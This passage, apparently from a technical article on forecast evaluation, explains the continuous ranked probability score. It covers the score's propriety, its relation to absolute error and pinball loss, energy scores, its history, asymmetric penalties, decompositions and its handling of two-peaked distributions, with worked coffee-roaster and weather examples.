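The second integral does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero when F = G and positive otherwise, because two CDFs that differ at a point must also differ over an interval to its right. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper, provided the second integral is finite.

In the two-outcome example, the second integral is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so no forecast can have a lower expected CRPS. The expected score is 0.83 higher for the uniform forecast and 2.5 higher for the certain forecast, because their CDFs differ from the true one. Matheson and Winkler made the same split in 1973 and described one term as rewarding honesty and the other as rewarding "expertise or sharpness", since an expert whose honest distribution is narrower can expect a better score.

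The split also separates the two forecasters who tied on MSE and MAE. The first knew that the roaster's sales vary more in December, and the second used the same standard deviation all year. In December, the first forecaster's expected CRPS is 22.6 kilograms and the second's is 26.4 kilograms. In the other months, the figures are 2.8 and 3.7 kilograms.

The proof works only if the true distribution has a finite mean. The second integral is half the expected distance between two independent outcomes, which is infinite if the mean is infinite, as with a tail index of 1 or less. Every forecast then has an infinite expected score, so the true distribution scores no better than any other. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the CRPS as proper for all distributions on the number line, but strictly proper only among those with a finite mean.

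An evaluator might not notice the problem, because individual scores can still be finite. If a forecast has a tail index of 0.8, the squared gap shrinks in proportion to 1/x^1.6, so its integral is finite. The formula with expected distances does not work for this forecast, because it subtracts one infinite number from another.

### How the CRPS relates to absolute error

A point forecast c is a distribution with all its probability at c. The gap between its CDF and the step function is 1 between c and y and 0 everywhere else, so

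CRPS = |c − y|.

The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. Averaged over many cases, it is the MAE.

The CRPS also has the same units as the outcome, because the integral multiplies squared probabilities, which have no units, by lengths along the outcome's axis. The roaster's scores are therefore in kilograms, and converting sales to pounds would multiply every score by 2.2 without changing any ranking.

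On a single outcome, a good distribution can score worse than a lucky point forecast. If the roaster sells exactly 100 kilograms, the log-normal forecast has a CRPS of 12.1 and a point forecast of 100 has a CRPS of 0. If the roaster sells 210 kilograms, the log-normal forecast scores 73.3 and the point forecast scores 110. Over many months, the log-normal forecast has the better average score.

For a standard normal outcome, the expected CRPS of the true distribution is 1/√π, or 0.564, while the expected absolute error of its median is √(2/π), or 0.798. Both forecasts use the same knowledge of the true distribution, but the first scores 29% lower because the CRPS treats a point forecast as if it were certain.

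The gap depends on the shape of the distribution. The true distribution's expected CRPS is always between 50% and 100% of its median's MAE. In the two-outcome example, it is exactly 50%. For an item that sells one unit in 5% of months and none in the others, it is 95% (0.0475 compared with 0.05), so issuing the full distribution instead of the median barely improves the score.

Gneiting and Raftery recommend the CRPS as a direct way to compare point forecasts with predictive distributions. The comparison is valid, but a forecaster whose predictions are closer to the outcome can still get a worse score. Suppose one forecaster issues normal distributions with the correct standard deviation of 1, and another issues only point forecasts, with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 0.8. The second forecaster's errors are 20% smaller on average, but their average CRPS is 0.638, worse than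 the first forecaster's 0.564. If the second forecaster attached a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 to each point forecast, their average CRPS would fall to 0.451.

### The energy score

Raising the distances in the CRPS to a power β gives a family of scoring rules:

ES(F, y) = E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β.

Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score, drawing on Gábor Székely's work on distances between distributions. The CRPS is the energy score with exponent β = 1. For any β between 0 and 2, the score is strictly proper among distributions for which E|X|^β is finite, so a smaller exponent allows heavier tails. For example, a distribution with a tail index of 0.8 meets this condition when β = 0.5 but not when β = 1.

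At β = 2, the first term is the squared error of the forecast's mean plus the forecast's variance, and the second term is exactly the variance. What remains is (μ_F − y)², the squared error of the mean, which is proper but not strictly proper. The two-outcome example shows how the forecasts' scores draw together as β approaches 2:

| Exponent β | Half-and-half | Uniform | Certain of 5 | Certain ÷ half-and-half |
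|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| 1 (CRPS) | 2.50 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 7.91 | 9.04 | 11.18 | 1.41 |
| 1.9 | 19.86 | 20.37 | 21.28 | 1.07 |
| 2 (squared error) | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 1.00 |

The energy score also works for a joint forecast of several quantities, such as sales in two shops, if |X − y| is the straight-line distance between two points. For wind direction, Gneiting and Raftery describe a version that uses the angle between two directions, so that 359° and 1° count as 2° apart.

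Modelers can also choose the exponent when training a model. Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN and a similar network with several scoring rules, including energy scores, and found that the choice of training score could affect how well the networks did on the various evaluation scores.

### From ranked categories to a continuous score

The CRPS developed from the ranked probability score, which the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed in 1969 for forecasts of ordered categories such as no rain, light rain and heavy rain. In its usual modern form, the ranked probability score adds up the squared differences between the cumulative forecast probabilities and the cumulative outcome.

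Suppose two forecasters both give heavy rain a 30% chance, and heavy rain falls. The first put the remaining 70% on light rain, and the second put it on no rain. The ranked probability score is 0.49 for the first and 0.98 for the second, because the second forecast was further from what happened. The logarithmic score would be the same for both, since it depends only on the 30% they gave to heavy rain.

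According to Wilks in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Epstein derived the score from decision theory. Epstein started with a simple problem in which someone can either pay a fixed cost to protect against bad weather or risk a larger loss, then extended it from two kinds of weather and two actions to any number of each.

Matheson and Winkler worked in decision analysis, where experts state probabilities for use in a model. They objected that existing rules for continuous quantities, such as the logarithmic score, depended on the density at the exact outcome but not on the probability nearby. They solved this by integrating over thresholds, and noted that a finite set of equally weighted thresholds gives a score equivalent to Epstein's. In a footnote, they added that Brown had found an apparently equivalent rule in a different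 way.

In the same report, Matheson and Winkler built another family of scores from the "newsboy problem", in which a newspaper seller loses money on both unsold copies and missed sales. The best order is a quantile of demand, and they integrated the seller's payoff over all quantile levels. The pinball form shows that the simplest member of each family is the CRPS, apart from a constant factor and terms that the forecaster cannot influence, although Matheson and Winkler called the two families "completely different". The journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (Matheson and Winkler, 1976), is now the standard reference for the score's origin.

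The CRPS was hard to use at first because its integral had few known solutions, and some early users approximated it numerically. In 2000 Hans Hersbach showed how to calculate the score for ensemble weather forecasts and split it into interpretable parts, and interest among atmospheric scientists revived. Gneiting and Raftery then placed it within a general theory of scoring rules, in a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. They used the expected-distance form to derive an exact formula for normal forecasts. Later software, including the R package described in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018), made such formulas easy to apply.

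Gneiting and Raftery gave a practical argument for scoring CDFs instead of densities. Rainfall forecasts often put a large share of the probability on exactly zero, where an ordinary density does not exist. In a 2005 forecasting competition whose outcomes could take only certain values, the logarithmic score encouraged participants to place extremely tall, narrow spikes of density on those values. This trick does not work with the CRPS, because moving 1% of the probability into a spike changes the CDF by at most 0.01 at any point, however tall the spike.

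In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024) call the CRPS the most commonly used scoring rule for forecasts of real-valued outcomes.

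## What does the score reward, and whose costs does it reflect?

The true distribution always has the best expected CRPS, but real forecasts are wrong to some degree, so it matters how the score weighs one kind of error against another. Errors in width are the simplest case. Suppose the outcome follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecast is also normal and has the right mean, but its standard deviation is s. The distance form of the CRPS gives an expected score of

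√(2/π) · √(1 + s²) − s/√π.

| Forecast standard deviation | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 0% | 0.798 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.610 | 2.23 |
| 1 (correct) | 90% | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.656 | 1.74 |
| 2.83 | over 99.9% | 0.798 | 2.02 |

If the outcome is normally distributed and a normal forecast has the correct mean, halving the forecast's standard deviation from its correct value raises the expected CRPS by 8%, and doubling it raises the score by 16%. A point forecast at the true mean does better only when the normal forecast is more than 2√2, or about 2.83, times too wide. The logarithmic score instead ranks the double-width forecast above the half-width one.

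These penalties are mild. The forecast with half the correct standard deviation has a 90% interval that misses 41% of outcomes, yet its CRPS is only 8% above the best possible. An error of 10% in the standard deviation, in either direction, adds less than 0.3%. An error in the mean adds more than an error of the same size in the standard deviation. A forecast with the correct standard deviation but a mean off by 0.4 has an expected CRPS of 0.609, about the same as one with half the correct standard deviation. A good CRPS is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's intervals are the right width, so their coverage is worth checking separately.

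### Too wide costs more than too narrow by the same factor

The pattern in the table extends beyond the normal distribution. A scale family is the set of distributions produced by multiplying an outcome by different positive constants. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) proved that within any scale family, a forecast too wide by a given factor has a worse expected CRPS than one too narrow by the same factor.

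The proof is short. A forecast F has an expected CRPS that exceeds the best possible score by

d(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx,

where G is the true distribution. Swapping F and G does not change this excess. Multiplying both quantities by σ stretches the horizontal axis, so it multiplies the excess by σ. Write G_σ for the true distribution stretched by a factor σ greater than 1. Then

d(G_σ, G) = d(G, G_σ) = σ · d(G_{1/σ}, G).

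The first step swaps the two distributions. The second shrinks both by a factor of σ, which turns G into G_{1/σ} and G_σ back into G. A forecast that is σ times too wide therefore has exactly σ times the excess of one that is σ times too narrow. In the table, the excess is 0.092 for the doubled standard deviation and 0.046 for the halved one.

The result depends on measuring errors as factors rather than differences. If one forecaster's standard deviation is too high by 0.5 and another's is too low by 0.5, the wide forecast has the better expected CRPS, 0.592 compared with 0.610. Saying that the CRPS favours overconfidence is therefore misleading without specifying which errors are being compared.

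Stretching the distribution of a quantity that cannot be negative also moves its centre. The coffee roaster's log-normal sales forecast has an expected CRPS of 31.3 kilograms if it is correct. Doubling every figure in it raises the expected score to 69.5, while halving every figure raises it to 50.4. The CRPS therefore penalizes forecasting double the true level more than forecasting half of it. Shifting the whole distribution up or down by the same number of kilograms raises the expected score equally.

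Buchweitz and colleagues derived similar results for other scores. The energy score with exponent β has the same asymmetry as the CRPS, but the ratio of the two penalties is σ^β instead of σ. The Dawid–Sebastiani score penalises forecasts that are too wide less than those that are too narrow. So does the logarithmic score in most of the scale families they examined, including the normal, exponential and gamma. Its asymmetry is reversed for the inverse gamma distribution and absent for the Cauchy, a very heavy-tailed distribution. The short proof does not work for the logarithmic score because swapping the forecast and the truth changes its excess.

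### How the asymmetry changes real rankings

The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of teams during the pandemic. Buchweitz and colleagues compared ten leading forecasters' predictions of weekly deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead, between April 2020 and March 2023. They ranked the forecasters separately for each state, date and horizon, then averaged the ranks, so states with many deaths had no extra influence.

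The hub's own combined forecast came first under both the CRPS and the logarithmic score, but the order below it changed. On average, the four forecasters with the widest distributions ranked two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete rose from sixth under the logarithmic score to second under the CRPS, while OliverWyman-Navigator fell from fourth to eighth.

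The same pattern appeared among the 50 best teams in the M5 competition to forecast Walmart sales. In both datasets, forecasters had submitted only quantiles, so the researchers had to construct a density to calculate the logarithmic score. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how the researchers estimated the density between quantiles and beyond the outermost ones.

A third test used 30 climate models' simulations of summer maximum temperatures from 1950 to 2014. At each of 3,055 locations, the researchers shifted each model's distribution to match the observed mean, then compared the spreads. Where a model's spread was too large by some factor, they made it too small by the same factor, which left it no more accurate as a ratio. This change still reduced the average excess CRPS for all 30 models. Where the spread was too small, they made it too large by the same factor, which reduced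 the average excess logarithmic score for all 30.

### Fitting a model by CRPS or by maximum likelihood

Forecasters also use scores to fit models, by choosing the parameters that give the best average score on past data. Minimizing the average logarithmic score is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method in statistics. If the model contains the true distribution, minimizing the logarithmic score and minimizing the CRPS both converge on it as data accumulate. Otherwise, they can settle on different forecasts.

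Suppose 90% of outcomes come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the other 10% from one with standard deviation 3, both with mean 0. A modeller who does not know this fits a single normal distribution. Maximum likelihood matches the overall variance, which gives a standard deviation of 1.34. Minimizing the CRPS gives 1.12, because rare large outcomes have less influence on the CRPS than on the likelihood. The 90% interval contains 93% of outcomes under the maximum likelihood fit and 89% under the CRPS fit. Both fits underestimate the far tails, with 99% intervals that contain about 97% and 96% of outcomes, respectively.

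Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, found a similar pattern in weather forecasts. They investigated why earlier studies had often reported that minimizing the CRPS gave sharper and better calibrated forecasts than maximum likelihood. They used temperatures from 11 sites in central Europe between 2011 and 2016, and forecasts from a 50-member ensemble for 6 to 96 hours ahead. Their regression models predicted the centre of each distribution from the ensemble's mean and the time of year, and its width from the ensemble's standard deviation. They fitted models for 311 combinations of site and lead time by both methods and tested each model on held-out data.

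With normal distributions, the two methods gave different results. At an Alpine site, maximum likelihood produced 90% intervals that contained too many outcomes at some lead times, while minimum CRPS produced narrower intervals that contained too few. The PIT histogram for the CRPS fit was flatter in the middle but had larger peaks near the ends. Neither method could correct for a distribution with the wrong shape.

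The disagreement almost disappeared when the researchers used a Student's t distribution, which has an extra parameter for the weight of its tails. Switching from the normal to the Student's t also improved most of the forecasts. It lowered the CRPS in 80% of the combinations when models were fitted by minimum CRPS, and the logarithmic score in 97% when they were fitted by maximum likelihood.

Gebetsberger and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 5,000 forecasts and outcomes from a known logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than the normal. When they fitted the correct logistic model, minimizing the CRPS and maximizing the likelihood both recovered the true parameters on average, but the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less. When they fitted a normal model instead, maximum likelihood again gave wider forecasts. They concluded that neither method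 is better in general, and that a large difference between the two fits is a sign that the assumed distribution is wrong.

### Hedging against a change in spread

Buchweitz and colleagues asked whether a forecaster who knows the past standard deviation exactly, but not how it will change, should issue the past distribution or stretch it. In their setup, the standard deviation is as likely to increase by any factor as to decrease by the same factor.

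If a normal outcome's standard deviation was 1 and will be either 0.5 or 2 with equal chance, then among normal forecasts with the right mean, a standard deviation of 1.15 gives the best expected CRPS and 1.46 gives the best expected logarithmic score. Both scores reward widening the forecast beyond 1, even though a forecast that is too narrow by a given factor gets a better expected CRPS than one that is too wide by the same factor.

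The two results are consistent because the forecast is now fixed and the truth varies. If the forecast standard deviation stays at 1, the excess CRPS is 0.092 when the true standard deviation is 2 but only 0.046 when it is 0.5. Widening the forecast reduces the larger loss. Buchweitz and colleagues found that whether widening or narrowing scores better can depend on both the score and the type of distribution. For an exponential distribution, the CRPS rewards widening, while a score based on squared differences between densities rewards narrowing.

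They present this as a limit on the idea that proper scores prevent hedging. But in this example hedging lowers the expected CRPS only slightly, from 0.774 to 0.772. A forecaster who knows that the two standard deviations are equally likely can lower it to 0.764 by issuing an equal mixture of the two normal distributions. Because that mixture is the forecaster's honest belief, propriety guarantees that it is the best forecast. Hedging helps only forecasters who leave their doubts about the spread out of the forecast, or who don't know enough to express them as a distribution.

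### Splitting the average score into three parts

An average CRPS does not show whether a forecaster is badly calibrated or simply lacks information. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that the expected value of any proper score can be split into terms that separate these problems. For the CRPS, the split compares three average scores:

- the score of the original forecasts;
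- the score of recalibrated forecasts, which replace each original forecast with the distribution of outcomes that actually follows it;
- the score of a constant forecast, which always issues the overall distribution of outcomes.

Miscalibration is the first score minus the second, or how much recalibration would help. Discrimination is the third minus the second, or how much better the recalibrated forecasts are than a constant one. Uncertainty is the third score, which depends only on the outcomes. Then

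average CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Suppose a trader forecasts the daily change in the price of coffee, which rises half the time and falls half the time, by up to 1 cent. The trader always knows the direction and treats every size of move as equally likely. In reality, large moves are more common, and the chance that a move in either direction is at most z cents is z² instead of z.

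| Forecast | Average CRPS (cents) |
|---|---|
| Trader's forecasts | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| Recalibrated forecasts | 2/15 = 0.133 |
| Constant forecast | 2/5 = 0.400 |

The trader's miscalibration is 0.167 − 0.133 = 0.033 and the discrimination is 0.400 − 0.133 = 0.267. Most of the possible improvement over the constant forecast comes from knowing the direction, and correcting the sizes would add a little more. Arnold and colleagues analyse a mathematically identical example from a 2005 paper by Candille and Talagrand.

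The split that Hersbach proposed in 2000 would give this trader a miscalibration of zero, because it pools all the forecasts. The trader's PIT values are too high when prices rise and too low when they fall, so the errors cancel and the overall histogram is flat. Hersbach designed the method for ensembles. For each gap between neighbouring ensemble members, it compares the forecast probability with how often the outcome fell below that gap. This is closely related to the rank histogram, but Leutbecher (2016) notes in *Ensemble Verification II* that the two are not identical. Hersbach's discrimination term can also be negative, which makes it hard to interpret.

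Real forecasts are difficult to recalibrate because they rarely repeat. If a forecast occurs only once, its recalibrated version is the single outcome that followed it. That version has a CRPS of zero, so the whole original score counts as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by requiring the recalibrated forecasts to keep the original order. If one forecast gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every threshold as another does, the same must hold after recalibration. Among the sets of distributions that obey this rule, they choose the one with the lowest average CRPS.

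The choice of method can change how miscalibrated a forecast appears. For one-day-ahead ensemble forecasts of rain at Frankfurt Airport, the average CRPS was 0.75 millimetres and the uncertainty was 1.21. Miscalibration was 0.08 under a slightly modified version of Hersbach's method and 0.34 under the new one, so the estimated benefit of recalibration was about four times as large. The new method fits the recalibrated forecasts to the same outcomes that it uses to score them, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually appear slightly miscalibrated in a finite sample. It also requires forecasts that can be ordered, and normal distributions with different standard deviations can't be, because their CDFs cross. Arnold and colleagues cut off the far tails to reduce this problem.

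They used the method to compare rain forecasts at Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich in 2015 and 2016. The raw ensembles discriminated well but were poorly calibrated. Statistical correction improved the CRPS. Correction methods that assumed a fixed distributional shape discriminated better, while more flexible ones were better calibrated. At longer lead times, the average CRPS worsened mainly because discrimination declined.

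Another way to diagnose a change in the CRPS is to approximate the forecasts and outcomes with a normal model. In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden describe software that does this at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using the mean and variance of errors at each location and lead time. This is easier to interpret than a general split of the score into components, but it relies on the normal approximation.

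### The costs of a stockist

The pinball form of the CRPS links it to practical decisions, such as how much stock to order. Suppose a shop buys coffee at €5 per kilogram and sells it for €20, and unsold coffee is worthless. Each kilogram the shop is short costs €15 in lost profit, and each surplus kilogram costs €5.

If the shop has already ordered a kilograms, one more kilogram gains €15 with probability 1 − F(a) and loses €5 with probability F(a). It is worth ordering more until

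15 · (1 − F(a)) = 5 · F(a), or F(a) = 15/20 = 0.75.

The best order is therefore the 75% quantile of demand. In general, if each unit of shortage costs u and each unit of surplus costs o, the best order is the quantile at level u/(u + o).

If the shop orders a and demand is y, the cost is u · (y − a) when it runs short and o · (a − y) when it has too much. This cost is exactly (u + o) times the pinball loss at level u/(u + o). If demand follows the roaster's log-normal distribution, the 75% quantile is 140 kilograms, and ordering that much costs the shop about €410 a month more, on average, than if it knew demand in advance. Ordering the median of 100 kilograms, which minimizes expected absolute error, would cost about €500, so a forecaster with the best possible MAE could still give the shop the wrong amount to order.

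The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1. It is therefore the average cost to a population of stockists with these features:

- each one's shortage and surplus costs add up to €2 per unit;
- every quantile level is equally common;
- each one orders the best quantity according to the forecast.

The roaster's expected CRPS of 31.3 kilograms corresponds to an average cost of €31.30 per stockist.

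This population is a convenient assumption, and real users may differ greatly from it. Half of its members lose more from a surplus than from a shortage, and only 1% have shortage costs more than 99 times their surplus costs. The requirement that the two costs add up to the same total for every user also matters. If every stockist instead lost €1 per surplus unit, and only their shortage costs differed, a user at level α would have total costs of €1/(1 − α), so the 99% user would count 50 times as much as the 50% user.

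The CRPS weights every quantile level equally, but the levels do not contribute equally to the score. For a correct normal forecast, the top tenth of levels contributes only 3.5% of the expected CRPS, because the pinball loss is small at extreme levels. Users who care mainly about rare high outcomes may want a score that gives those outcomes more weight.

### When one quantile is enough

If a forecast will serve a single user with a known and constant ratio of shortage to surplus costs, the pinball loss at that user's quantile is a better guide than the CRPS. It measures the user's actual cost, apart from a constant factor. The three normal forecasts from the start of this section illustrate the difference, with outcomes again following a standard normal distribution:

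| Forecast standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Pinball loss at 50% | Pinball loss at 90% | Pinball loss at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.072 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.564 | 0.399 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.399 | 0.258 | 0.047 |

A user with equal shortage and surplus costs needs the median, so all three forecasts are equally good. A user who needs the 90% quantile should prefer the forecast that is too narrow over the one that is too wide, as the CRPS does. The wide forecast is much better for a user who needs the 99% quantile, such as a clinic where running out of a drug costs 99 times as much as having too much. If the clinic chose between these two forecasts by CRPS, it would pick the narrow one and increase its expected cost by 55%.

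The pinball loss at a single quantile ignores errors elsewhere in the distribution, and those errors will matter if the user's costs change. It can also take many outcomes to compare forecasts of an extreme quantile, since demand should exceed the 99% quantile in only about 1% of periods. If the cost ratio varies within a known range, the user can average the pinball loss over that range. The CRPS makes more sense when a forecast has many different users or when nobody knows their costs.

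### Learning a score from the results of decisions

Costs are sometimes too complicated to write down, even when an organization can observe the results of its decisions. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, propose learning a score from those results. Their method starts with the CRPS and uses a neural network to stretch some parts of the outcome scale, where errors then count more, and compress others. It trains the network to make the adjusted score match the value of the resulting decision. The score remains proper because the method applies the same order-preserving transformation to both the forecast and the outcome.

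They tested the method on a seafood distributor that decides how much tuna to buy each month, using real market data. The distributor pays c per unit, sells at price p and pays h to store each leftover unit. For an order a and demand y, its profit is

p · min(y, a) − c · a − h · max(a − y, 0).

Shahroudi and colleagues measured agreement between scores and profits with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed and around 0 when they are unrelated. On test data, the ordinary CRPS had a tau with profit of −0.22 in one subset and 0.51 in another, an average of 0.15. The learned score raised these to 0.70 and 0.79. They report an average of 0.73 after alignment.

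The improvement is large, but it does not show how much more the distributor would earn by choosing forecasts with the learned score. The researchers calculated agreement across individual test cases, and profit varies between cases for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The formula above can be rewritten as

(p − c) · y − (p + h) · (pinball loss at level (p − c)/(p + h)).

The first term is the profit the distributor would make with perfect knowledge of demand. It is higher in months with strong demand or a large margin, regardless of the forecast. So even the pinball loss that exactly matches the distributor's costs could rank months quite differently from profit.

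In this example, the distributor also knows its prices and costs, so it can calculate the right quantile level each month without a neural network. The learned score cannot reproduce that pinball loss exactly, because it reweights ranges of demand rather than quantile levels. The method would be more useful for decisions with no such formula, if there were enough past results to learn from. Shahroudi and colleagues warn that the learned score may not work well on new cases if the training data are unrepresentative.

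## Can the score tell a two-peaked distribution from a one-peaked one?

The CRPS is strictly proper, so in expectation it always ranks a correct two-peaked forecast above a one-peaked one. But the margin is often small. An evaluator may need many outcomes to detect it, and a one-peaked forecast can score better than a two-peaked one with a modest fault.

### A small penalty for missing the gap

Suppose each outcome is equally likely to come from either of two normal distributions, centred at −2 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 5. Its density is 0.200 at each centre but only 0.054 at 0.

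| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| True mixture | 1.283 | 2.05 |
| Single normal, mean 0, variance 5 | 1.310 | 2.22 |
| Correct peaks, weighted 60% and 40% | 1.311 | 2.07 |
| Certain of 0 | 2.017 | infinite |

The first CRPS figure is half the expected distance between two independent outcomes. Half the time, both outcomes come from the same peak and are 1.13 apart on average. Otherwise, they come from different peaks and are 4.00 apart on average. The overall average is 2.57, and half of that is 1.283.

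The single normal has no gap in the middle, yet its expected CRPS is only 2% worse than the best possible. If the outcome were normal, a normal forecast with a standard deviation about a third too large would also score 2% worse than the best possible. The point forecast scores 57% worse than the best possible for the two-peaked outcome, so most of the improvement over it comes from giving a spread of any shape.

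The third forecast has both peaks in the right places with the right widths, and its only error is to favour one of them by 60 to 40. Its expected CRPS is still slightly worse than the single normal's, but its logarithmic score is much better.

This happens because the CRPS compares cumulative distribution functions (CDFs). At 0 the single normal has more than three times the true density, but its CDF is never more than 0.10 away from the true one, because the excess probability in the middle offsets the shortfall at the peaks. The CRPS squares that difference, which adds at most 0.01 to the expected penalty at any point. The 60/40 forecast puts too much probability at one peak, and that surplus stays in the cumulative total across the gap, so its CDF is off by 0.08 to 0.10 everywhere between −1 and 1.

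The penalty grows as the peaks move apart. For the coffee roaster's two-peaked sales (about 50 or 150 kilograms, each with a standard deviation of 10), the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 27.8 kilograms. A single normal with the same mean and variance scores 30.5, or 10% worse. The penalty approaches about 20% as the peaks narrow to single points, as in the earlier two-outcome example.

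### How many forecasts it takes to see the difference

The single normal's penalty is 0.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) under the logarithmic score and 0.028 in the units of the outcome under the CRPS, so the two numbers are not comparable. Expressing each penalty as a percentage of a score doesn't make them comparable either, because the logarithmic score has no natural zero. Recording the outcome in centimetres instead of metres would add 4.6 to every forecaster's logarithmic score, which would change the percentages without changing how the forecasters rank.

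One way around this is to find the error in spread that worsens each score as much as missing the gap between the two peaks. For the CRPS, that error is making a normal forecast's standard deviation 32% too large. For the logarithmic score, the figure is 62%.

A more practical comparison is how many forecasts an evaluator needs. Suppose the evaluator subtracts the true mixture's score from the single normal's in each case and tests whether the average difference is zero. The CRPS differences have a mean of 0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.103. For the logarithmic score the mean is 0.172 and the standard deviation 0.507. With independent outcomes, an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level takes about

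((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / mean)²

forecasts, which is about 108 for the CRPS and 68 for the logarithmic score. The CRPS therefore needs about 1.6 times as much data, which is a real handicap but not a crippling one.

The logarithmic score does better here because it ranks forecasts by likelihood. If one of two forecasts is true and both are equally plausible beforehand, no other rule has a better chance of picking the right one. That argument doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong.

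### Should only the density at the outcome count?

A scoring rule is *local* if the only part of the forecast it uses is the probability or density given to the value that occurred. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) credits José Bernardo with the 1979 result that the logarithmic score is the only one that is both local and proper. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* likewise concludes that there is effectively only one such score for a continuous variable. The result does not hold for yes-or-no events, where one probability fixes the other. It also assumes that the score ignores the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome, which some other proper scores use.

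Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues for local scores. A nonlocal score may depend largely on how a forecaster spread probability over values that did not occur, and Du sees no good reason to reward that. Du criticizes the CRPS in particular. For a fixed forecast, the slope of the CRPS with respect to the outcome y is 2F(y) − 1, so the score is best when the outcome falls on the forecast's median, however little probability the forecast put there.

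The two-peaked mixture has its median in the gap:

| Outcome | Forecast | Density at outcome | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (between the peaks) | Mixture | 0.054 | 0.73 | 2.92 |
| 0 (between the peaks) | Single normal | 0.178 | 0.52 | 1.72 |
| 2 (at a peak) | Mixture | 0.200 | 1.12 | 1.61 |
| 2 (at a peak) | Single normal | 0.120 | 1.19 | 2.12 |

The single normal does better on both scores when the outcome is 0, and the mixture does better when it is 2. But the mixture gets a better CRPS at 0 than at 2, although its density at 0 is only about a quarter of its density at 2.

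This can also make the CRPS rank two forecasts in an odd order. If the whole mixture is shifted up by 2, its peaks are at 0 and 4. When the outcome is 0, the shifted forecast gives it a density of 0.200 and scores 1.12, while the original gives it a density of 0.054 and gets a better score, 0.73. Du has a similar example with narrower peaks, where the CRPS gives the better score to a forecast that assigned the outcome zero density. Du adds that if outcomes always fall very close to 0 and a modeller can only slide a fixed two-peaked shape left or right, minimizing the CRPS would put the gap between the peaks over the outcomes.

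These examples don't contradict propriety, because neither forecast is the true distribution. Whether the CRPS ranked the forecasts badly depends on what they are for. The original mixture is centred on the outcome, and a random draw from it misses by 2.0 on average, compared with 2.4 for the shifted one. A shop that stocks the median would order exactly the right amount with the original and 2 units too many with the shifted forecast. But the original gives a 6% chance of landing within half a unit of 0 and the shifted forecast gives 19%, so someone who needs that probability should prefer the shifted forecast.

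### Credit for near misses

Supporters of distance-sensitive scores think a forecaster who was nearly right deserves more credit than one who was far off. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an example in which three forecasters divide a wind farm's possible output into five equal ranges. All three put 60% probability on the middle range, where the output falls.

| Probabilities for the five ranges | Logarithmic score | Sum of squared errors | Ranked probability score |
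|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 20%, 60%, 20%, 0% | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 10%, 10%, 60%, 10%, 10% | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20%, 0%, 60%, 0%, 20% | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The logarithmic score is the same for all three forecasts because each gave the outcome a probability of 60%. Squared error on the individual probabilities gives the best score to the forecast that spread the remaining 40% most evenly. It scores the other two equally, even though one put that 40% next to the outcome and the other put it at the extremes. Only the ranked probability score, the version of the CRPS for ordered categories, ranks the forecasts by how close to the outcome they put the 40%. That ranking is useful to a grid operator who must make up any shortfall in power.

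Moving probability towards the outcome from either side, without crossing it, never worsens the CRPS, but the forecast with the most probability near the outcome does not always score best. The shifted mixture had far more probability close to 0 than the original, but it placed three quarters of its total above the outcome, and squaring the cumulative error penalizes that imbalance. Du traces the unqualified claim that the CRPS rewards probability near the outcome to a 1970 paper by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, who used a restrictive definition of distance and acknowledged that the result fails under an alternative one.

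### What one surprise can do

Another objection to the logarithmic score is that it gives an infinite penalty when an outcome the forecaster had ruled out occurs. The economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1998 that this makes the score far too sensitive to small differences between tiny probabilities, though he favoured the quadratic score, which is not sensitive to distance either. Gneiting and Raftery suggested that the CRPS, which needs no density, might serve as a standard score for real-valued quantities.

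A finite penalty can also distort the comparison. Suppose a faulty sensor reports an outcome of 10 in the two-peaked example. The mixture's logarithmic score is 33.6 and the single normal's is 11.7. That one error cancels the advantage the mixture would gain over about 127 ordinary outcomes. The CRPS is 8.72 for the mixture and 8.74 for the single normal, so the error barely affects the comparison.

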